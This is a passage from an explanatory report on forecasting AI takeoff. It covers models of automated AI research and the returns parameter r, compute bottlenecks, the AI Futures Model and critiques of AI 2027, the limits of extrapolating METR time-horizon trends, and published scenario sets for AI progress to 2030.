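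| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two doublings | 26 months | 24 months | 22 months |
| First ten doublings | 242 months | 120 months | 70 months |
| Tenth doubling alone | 42 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and a modest change in *r* determines whether they take six years or twenty. At *r* = 1.2, the equation predicts infinite efficiency after 93 months. Real software would hit some limit first, or the exponents would change.

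The cases are much harder to tell apart early on. After two doublings, their timing differs by less than four months, so someone who watched fully automated research for two years might still be unsure which case applied.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it does not follow if *r* is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish an explosion, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up, perhaps only temporarily, without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff or chips.

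### Estimates of r

When software improves at a steady rate, growing research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. So λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of *A*, and *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, become three times as efficient each year. They assume that research effort also triples each year, because staff and computing power have both grown at around that rate. That makes *r* equal to ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates of algorithmic progress they list.

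| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (whole development process) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (whole development process) | 2.1 |

Some of the values are above 1 and others are below it. They would remain uncertain even if everyone agreed on the rate of algorithmic progress, because nobody outside the companies knows how fast research effort is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this has made total research effort grow faster than threefold, every value in the table is too high for the present, unless algorithms are also improving faster.

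Cunningham and colleagues cite two older studies of past progress in software, one by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho and the other by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Both found that the stock of earlier discoveries was not enough by itself to make progress speed up, which means that β is positive in the notation above. This rules out an acceleration with a constant number of human researchers, but the studies don't show whether progress would accelerate if better software also supplied the researchers.

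### Whether a shortage of chips stops the loop

In the derivation, research effort consisted only of thinking, but AI researchers also run experiments, which need chips. Effort can instead be modeled as *L*^α × *E*^(1 − α), where *L* is researchers, *E* is experimental compute, and α is the weight on researchers. If compute stays fixed, only *L* grows with *A*, and progress speeds up only if α × *r* is above 1. With an α of two thirds and an *r* of 1.2, α × *r* is 0.8, and the ten doublings take 242 months instead of 70.

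A company that spends efficiently divides its budget between inputs in proportion to these weights, so its spending gives a rough idea of α. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. With α at one third, *r* would have to exceed 3, more than any value in the table. But the salary figure is for training particular models and may not hold for research as a whole, and the share would probably change once AI labour became cheap.

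The formula itself may also be wrong. It implies that adding researchers can always partly make up for a shortage of chips. If the two inputs are strict complements, like cooks and ovens, adding more AI researchers would speed up work at first and then make no difference. If they are close substitutes, a shortage of chips hardly matters, because researchers can redesign their experiments to use less compute.

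In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute staff for compute. They looked at how the companies' use of staff and compute had varied with the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that experiments may need to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If so, a company with ten times as much compute may be able to run no more useful experiments than before. The results differ considerably depending on whether the analysis allows for this.

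Eth and Davidson treat a software-only explosion as a real possibility. Erdil and Besiroglu helped build GATE, which does not allow for one. A better estimate of *r* would not resolve this disagreement if the two sides differ on how staff and compute combine. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that could resolve it, in which a company would give its teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. They admit this would be expensive and offer a survey of managers as a cheap substitute.

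Compute may also limit the benefit of better algorithms. The usual assumption is that capability depends on *A* × *T*, where *A* represents algorithms and *T* is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. With *A* at 50 and *T* at 100, both formulas give 5,000. If *T* then stops growing while automated research raises *A* to 1,000, the first gives 100,000 and the second only 10,000.

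Hans Gundlach and others found that past algorithmic progress has been much greater for large models than for small ones, which counts against the usual assumption. But this may be because companies expected more compute and looked for algorithms that would use it. If compute stopped growing, companies might look for different algorithms. There is little historical evidence on this, because compute has grown throughout.

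### How strong the loop is now

AI does not yet do all AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues also derive a condition for partial automation. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

*r* × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A regression of the index on compute gives 6.5 for the last term. With *r* at 1, the condition holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

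The best available estimate of the speed-up is about 9 percent per index point. Staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude sped up their work roughly fourfold in early 2026, whereas in February 2025 studies had not clearly shown any speed-up. The index rose by 16 points between the models of those two dates, and the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because faster work by staff is only one part of research.

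That would suggest that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but the conclusion depends heavily on *r*. With the tenfold estimate of yearly algorithmic progress, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the speed-up went from none to twofold over the first 12 points and from twofold to fourfold over the last 4, the gain per point rose from about 6 percent to 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a METR (2026) note on the paper, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and name the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

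The economic loop may add to the research loop. In the fuller version of the model, AI also raises revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and the strengths of the separate loops add up. A research loop with a strength of 0.6, about what the figures above imply, and an economic loop with a strength of 0.5 would together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. GATE includes only the economic loop, and a model of software research alone includes only the research loop.

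The paper also describes futures other than lasting acceleration or steady slowdown. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that step's compute to zero, training still needs half as much compute as before, so progress spurts and then stops. AI might also become very good at the narrow work of optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without getting much better at most other jobs. Gains in software efficiency would then accelerate with little effect on the economy. Models that use a single number for AI capability, as GATE and many others do, cannot represent such uneven ability.

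### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project simulates the same loop in much more detail. Its model's inputs are the projected compute and staff of the leading AI company and METR's measurements of coding time horizons. The model extrapolates the time horizon to the level that the modellers assume an Automated Coder needs. In the next stage, AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. The last stage ends at superintelligence, which the project defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

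The project relies on research taste to get around the shortage of chips. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company soon has more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. A researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment, so progress can continue with the same chips. Taste alone can keep progress accelerating only if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, a comparison much like the one between λ and β.

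With the median parameters, if only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research would take 20 percent longer than the last. But in 38 percent of the simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17 percent each takes at most 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about 26 years in the median case and a little over three years at a ratio of 0.7. Takeoffs in the full model are faster than this because compute keeps growing and better coding helps somewhat. The results range from superintelligence within months of full research automation to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more chips are available.

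The date of the Automated Coder depends most on a different parameter: whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this parameter alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, found that his own date moves five years later, to 2034, if he assumes that every doubling is equally hard. If he also assumes that the recent pace of about four months per doubling continues, he gets 2030.

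The METR model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Fewer parameters make a model easier to understand and less likely to fit noise, but they also limit the kinds of takeoff it can represent. Both groups recognise this trade-off, and the AI Futures Project adjusts its model's results when forecasting. The model's median for the Automated Coder is late 2030, but Eli Lifland, another of the modellers, set his own at mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of data. He also adjusted the takeoff forecast to be faster, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43 to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip production and the wider economy.

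### AI 2027, its critics and its record

The project's earlier models supported *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timeline model. One of its main targets was a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones together take 45 more, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. This happens whether the horizon starts at one minute or one hour, so today's level of ability has little influence on the result. Titotal also argued that the evidence did not support such a curve.

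The project still prefers an accelerating curve. It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which means an infinite time horizon, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. This is a reason to expect a bend, but not to expect it soon or in any particular shape. In the current model, users can choose an accelerating curve, a steady exponential or a slower one.

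The project found other errors in its old model. It had unknowingly assumed that software research never gets harder, so that doubling the speed of research would double the rate of progress for ever. A programming bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. The model had also left out the compute needed for experiments.

These corrections made a large difference. With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. The project attributes about two of the five years to a weaker effect of early automation, one to the inclusion of experimental compute, one to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and one to other parameter updates. By that account, three of the five years came from changes in how the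 model works and two from new input values.

The AI Futures Project has also compared *AI 2027* with actual events. It first estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, later at about 75 percent, and in its August 2026 update at 70 to 90 percent. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would come after about 37 months at 65 percent of the pace, and after 27 to 34 months at 70 to 90 percent.

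That is a good result for such a specific scenario, and it is evidence against the view that AI would stall in 2025 or 2026. But it is a weak test of the takeoff, because the scenario relies mainly on extrapolated trends until the end of 2026, and AI's effect on its own development begins to dominate only in 2027. Someone who thinks *r* is 0.8 could have written almost the same account of the first two years. Stretching the rest of the scenario by a constant factor assumes that the loop will speed up once AI does the research, which is the point in dispute.

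The people who graded the scenario also wrote it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential takeoff models by challenging their core assumptions and comparing their predictions with outcomes, as already happens with climate and economic models.

### Parameters and structure

Swapping inputs between models can help show whether forecasters disagree about parameters. If Davidson's model gave Lifland's answer when run with Lifland's figures, better measurements could settle their dispute. Much of the disagreement over dates is about parameters. New data on compute and algorithms shifted the forecast from Davidson's model by about ten years, and changing the assumed difficulty of successive time-horizon doublings can shift the AI Futures Model's forecast by twenty-one years.

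*r* is also a parameter, but its value determines whether takeoff speeds up or slows down. Companies could narrow the range of estimates for *r* considerably by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues ask for these figures.

GATE cannot produce a software intelligence explosion with any parameter values, and a model with only one kind of capability cannot produce an acceleration confined to narrow skills. Changing parameter values also would not settle disputes over whether researchers can make up for missing chips, or whether better algorithms help without more compute. Kokotajlo expects little evidence about takeoff within a year and thinks that, for now, how to model takeoff matters more than the parameter values.

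The 38 percent from the AI Futures Model is therefore a probability conditional on that model's equations. The corresponding figure for GATE would be near zero because of what its designers left out. A planner could average the two, but the data used in the models doesn't show how to weight them. Takeoff can look like a Level 2 problem within a single model, but it is at Level 4 across models whose builders reject one another's equations.

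## Extrapolating trends, and where it fails

Researchers who model takeoff disagree about which equations describe AI research. Extrapolation avoids that dispute by assuming that a stable trend will continue, whatever its causes. It can rank possible futures only until its likely error grows as large as the differences between them.

### How errors grow with distance

The most thorough test of the method comes from outside AI. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for technologies that range from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

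*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

Here *y*ₜ is the log of the cost in year *t*, μ is the average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Shocks accumulate in this model. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels more expensive, the next year's change starts from the higher price, and the price has no tendency to return to its earlier trend.

To forecast τ years ahead, one estimates μ from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it from the latest value. New shocks add to the squared error in proportion to τ. The estimate of μ is also slightly off, and because that mistake repeats every year, it adds τ²/*m*. In units of *K*², the expected squared error is

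(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*),

where the first factor allows for the fact that *K* is an estimate too. The table applies the formula to a *K* of 0.15, the value for solar panels. Each entry is the typical factor by which the true cost ends up above or below the forecast.

| Years ahead | Short record (5 yearly changes) | Long record (33 yearly changes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
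| 20 | 8.3 | 2.4 |

The length of the record hardly affects the error of a forecast one year ahead. At ten years, uncertainty about the growth rate contributes two thirds of the squared error with the short record and less than a quarter with the long one.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula by hindcasting, which means using only the data up to a past date to forecast later values that are already known. They started with 66 technologies, kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good years tend to follow good years. Allowing for this raises the ten-year factors in the table to roughly 5 and 2. Longer records gave smaller errors, as they should if growth rates stay constant.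 Even with 33 yearly changes to forecast from, a cost that had been falling by 10 percent a year had a 5 percent chance of being higher after 17 years.

The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide which ones were improving, and a real forecaster would have only the earlier part of that record. The 13 technologies they dropped include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compares this method with one that ties cost to cumulative production. The added information makes the second method only slightly more accurate, and the two usually miss in the same direction.

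AI measures are improving much faster than the technologies in this test. Technologies that improved faster also had more scatter around their trends, and the fastest in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 log units a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that METR's time horizon has grown by 1.93 log units a year since 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the DNA sequencing figure measures cost and the time horizon measures capability, but it suggests that AI forecasters should expect large errors. They also have only short records to extrapolate from.

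### METR's time horizon

Kwa and others introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt every task several times, and fits the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the human working time, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80 percent time horizon is a quarter of *h*. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean it works alone for 12 hours.

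METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026 and fitted exponential trends over three periods. The longest fit uses results from the older task set for its earliest models. The table extends each trend from METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Reaching a 167-hour work-month from there takes 3.8 doublings, and reaching a 2,000-hour work-year takes 7.4.

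| Period of the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The 12-hour starting value includes a correction that the rates do not. In March 2026, after publishing the rates, METR fixed a mistake that had made all its curves too shallow. The mistake had lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, and fixing it cut recent values by up to 20 percent, or about a third of a doubling (METR, 2026). The horizon doubled about 6.5 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a new fit would probably lengthen the 131-day doubling time by only about 5 percent.

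Noise in the starting value matters more. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from 5 hours moves every forecast date more than five months later, and starting from 66 hours moves it almost eleven months earlier.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's data to the same two targets, using fits that start in 2019 and 2023. It presents the results as what would follow if the trend continues, without taking a position on whether it will. The three rows above are also best read as trend-based scenarios. Ranking them by likelihood requires judging which period's trend still holds.

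The three rates can be checked by extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025. For a year later, the slowest rate, that of 2019, gives 3.4 hours, the middle one 6.3 and the fastest 15. The first value falls below the interval for Opus 4.6, and the other two fall inside it. This is only weak evidence against a return to the 2019 rate, because the starting value is uncertain by nearly a factor of two. The check does not distinguish between the other two rates.

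### A changed rate

A long record helps a forecast only if the old trend still holds. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that, in data up to December 2025, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before it. The new rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of around 8. Extrapolating the old rate from April 2024 would have given a score about 14 points too low two years later, an error of nearly a year's progress at the new rate.

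This may be partly because companies used more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits it with driving gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A forecaster with only the earlier scores could not have estimated how much this would add.

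The scale of a measure can also make a rate appear to change. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and concludes that human working time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, but with a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lee gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. The fit that starts in 2023 therefore includes this easier range, and some of the fast growth it shows may come from the scale.

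The choice of tasks has a similar effect. When METR moved to the larger task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement but thinks it measures a slightly different trend.

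### A measure that runs out

Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and scores can barely rise even if ability does. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of much later systems, because tests hard enough for them do not exist yet. METR's measure was meant to solve this by rating easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long they take humans, but it still needs long tasks to measure more capable systems.

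By spring 2026, METR's task suite had too few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. No task takes more than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

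Near the top of the range, the horizon estimate depends on details that ought to be minor. METR recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although that would be a strictly better performance, the 50 percent horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, because the curve drops more steeply when it doesn't have to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cuts the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably push the estimate up as well. Correcting for them might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, but METR cannot rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent.

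An error of this size has little effect on a trend that covers six years and many doublings. It matters much more for a trend fitted to two years, and more still for a claim that progress has sped up in the past few months. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limits, one of its main authors wrote that many people overstate its precision.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

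This extends the range of the measure, but the work-year in the table is still far longer than any task METR can check directly. METR counts only coherent work that people could not easily divide among themselves, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Timing a person on a 2,000-hour task would take about a year.

### A target the measure misses

A trend can continue perfectly and still be of little use for predicting the event a planner cares about. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and its sample of human workers is small and biased. A computer scores every task, and few tasks involve scarce resources or penalise mistakes. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

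METR accepts much of this. Its task times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who already knows the project. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. But METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, so Witkin's conclusion goes too far. The graph does show that AI is improving quickly at work that a computer can check.

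The gap matters less if it is constant. Suppose AI's time horizon on real office work is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks. Real work then lags by 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at a doubling time of 131 days, and a planner could add 14 months to each date. But if the horizon on real work also grows more slowly, the lag lengthens every year, and no fixed correction is enough.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the lag is lengthening, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real task that AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Four months at one company is a short record, and by Farmer and Lafond's formula it provides little evidence about the long-run rate. But the data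 measure the work that forecasters want to predict, for which METR's suite is only a proxy.

METR's November update also found that models were weak at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next is a large part of research, so high scores on coding tasks may overstate how close AI is to replacing researchers.

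Growth rates differ even between narrow tests. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Those horizons double every 246 to 387 days, depending on the type of question. Someone who extrapolated that trend would expect each milestone much later than someone who extrapolated METR's, although both are real exponential trends.

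### Inputs that cannot keep growing

AI has improved partly because companies have kept using more compute. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by more than 2,500. Better chips would cover part of the increase, but the rest would require more chips, power stations and money, none of which can grow faster than the economy for long.

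*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that 46 percent of the growth in time horizons came from better algorithms and the rest from compute. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving as before, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285. A time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would then reach one work-year in late 2031 instead of September 2028. The slowdown could be worse, because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms.

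Past data on the time horizon do not show whether such a limit is coming. Growth that will eventually level off follows an S-shaped curve, and the early part of that curve looks exponential. METR decided against fitting an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of slowing, and because small differences in early data lead to very different ceilings. Farmer and Lafond's tests offer little reassurance here, since they concern costs. Compute is a quantity, and in their exploratory work on quantities produced, they found steady exponential growth less dependable.

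A forecaster can look for limits in the inputs to AI progress, as METR did at Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding had changed several times during the work.

### When the rate depends on the level

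If AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate rises with ability, so extrapolating at a constant rate underestimates progress. In the takeoff models, *r* largely determines how long this acceleration lasts.

METR looked for this effect in the same investigation, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes the main result, which is that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (recursive self-improvement) explains that a hiring spree, new data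 or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think these could explain why it has lasted.

This is the most direct evidence that the rate has begun to depend on the level, but outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Infobae adds that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Infobae also says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case any return to normal would look like an acceleration.

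The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. Including the unreleased models rules out that reading. Outside forecasters may therefore be extrapolating from data that lag behind the companies' latest models.

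Forecasters who accept METR's figures still have to decide what to extrapolate. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be. If it continues at this pace, the next two years will bring as much progress as four years did at the old pace. If the pace keeps doubling every year, they will bring nearly nine years' worth, and if it falls back to the old pace, they will bring two. All three assumptions are consistent with past data, and one year of faster growth is too little to tell which is right.

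### Deliberate pauses and sudden jumps

People can also slow a trend on purpose. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and US President Donald Trump did not.

A six-month halt in progress would delay every later milestone by six months. Permanently halving the rate of progress would delay distant milestones more than near ones, because it would double the remaining wait. If companies stopped releasing models but kept training them, the public trend data would stall while the models' capabilities kept rising. The trend data provide no basis for estimating the probability of any of these scenarios, because METR's fits cover years without an industry-wide pause. Forecasts may also affect the outcome, since a prediction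 of very fast progress gives developers a reason to slow down.

Extrapolation can also fail when progress suddenly jumps ahead of the trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (AI Impacts, 2020) searched 37 technology trends for such jumps. It found ten events that each clearly added more progress on some measure than the previous trend would have brought in another century. One was the first nuclear weapon, which was far more powerful for its weight than any earlier explosive.

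AI Impacts found ten jumps in 37 trends, but it looked mainly at cases that people had suggested as likely jumps, and some of the series run for centuries. The chance of a jump of that size in a given series in a given year is therefore much lower than ten in 37. This is consistent with Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, whose cost records include several clear breaks that were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. Both studies cover technologies that people developed, so they don't show how often a trend would jump once AI did the research.

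### How far ahead trends can rank futures

Despite these weaknesses, extrapolation has a fair record compared with its main alternative, expert opinion. Farmer and Lafond point out that official and expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Experts have also repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues single out trends in compute and investment, along with the regular gains from larger models, as inputs with predictive value. Growth in the Epoch index has also been steady since its 2024 break. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the index's growth over the previous two years at 14 points a year, close to the 15 it had found with data to 2025.

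The record is worse on changes of pace. Zvi reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. A straight extrapolation of Anthropic's earlier scores would have been further off, because it assumes no speed-up.

The three METR rates give a rough idea of a ranking's limits. After one year, projections from the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of 5, which is little more than the noise in a single measurement, often a factor of two in either direction. The projections differ by a factor of 23 after two years and 110 after three.

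AI is more likely to reach a time horizon of one work-month on tasks like METR's by the end of 2028 than later, unless a pause, a shortage of inputs or some other break intervenes. Even starting from the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 and growing at the slowest of the three rates, the horizon would reach one work-month in October 2028. The same method gives dates from April 2027 to September 2030 for a horizon of one work-year, but nobody has tested the scale at that length.

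For work that a computer can check, trends suggest that growth over the next one to two years is more likely to continue at something like its pace since 2023 than to return to the 2019 pace, and that a halt is the least likely of the three. The evidence is too weak to say whether further acceleration is more likely than steady growth, because most of it comes from one company's redacted data. The ranking is less certain for messy work, because Naam's figures suggest slower growth there. Trends can't show whether a takeoff is more likely to take months or decades, because no series yet covers a period in which AI did the research without people.

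## Published scenario sets, with and without likelihoods

Scenario writers describe several contrasting futures in enough detail for planners to test policies against them. Because they do not need a trend to continue, they can include a stall or a takeoff that no extrapolation would produce. *AI 2027* follows one path, but governments and researchers have also published sets that cover several. Only one of the five sets compared here ranks its futures by likelihood.

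### Four speeds of progress

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sorts futures by how quickly AI improves up to 2030. It is a working paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and does not represent the organisation's official views. The team reviewed research published up to October 2025 and interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics. They rated AI in each future on nine scales of ability, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation, where 5 means roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. If progress stalls, AI's scores are the same in 2030. If progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven scales and 4 on the two that involve robots.

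The paper also translates each scenario into time horizons at a 50 percent success rate, using a different assumption for each scenario about how the horizon grows.

| Scenario | Assumed growth of the time horizon | Software horizon in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
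| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues list evidence for and against each scenario. The case for a stall is that larger models may already be bringing smaller gains than developers expected, and that training models to reason may not help much outside mathematics and programming. AI research has also gone through dormant periods before. The case against a stall is that researchers will probably find some better algorithms by 2030, and even disappointing returns from scale would bring some progress.

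Cost could slow progress, since each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. AI-written text is also filling the web, which may make the web a worse source of training data. But the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and Goldman Sachs projected that the five highest-spending US companies would invest $736 billion over 2025 and 2026.

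The main reason to expect continued progress is an estimate that chips, power and data will allow training runs with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030. Current AI systems mostly cannot keep learning after release the way people do, and the main doubt is whether any method will let them.

An acceleration depends on how much AI helps with its own development. AI already writes a lot of code and has improved some of the algorithms companies use to train it, but trials of its benefit to developers have had conflicting results. Developers with coding assistants finished 26 percent more tasks in the same time in one set of trials, but in another trial experienced developers worked about 20 percent more slowly with AI, although they believed it had sped them up. METR's later finding that progress inside Anthropic had sped up is stronger evidence for this scenario than any of these trials.

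Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to discount any of the four scenarios. They assign no probabilities, saying the uncertainties make this difficult. But when they asked the nine specialists what they expected by 2030, the answers matched slowing or continuing progress. Some specialists also found a halt plausible, and some found superintelligence plausible. This suggests that the two middle scenarios are more likely than the two extremes, but it doesn't rank the scenarios within either pair.

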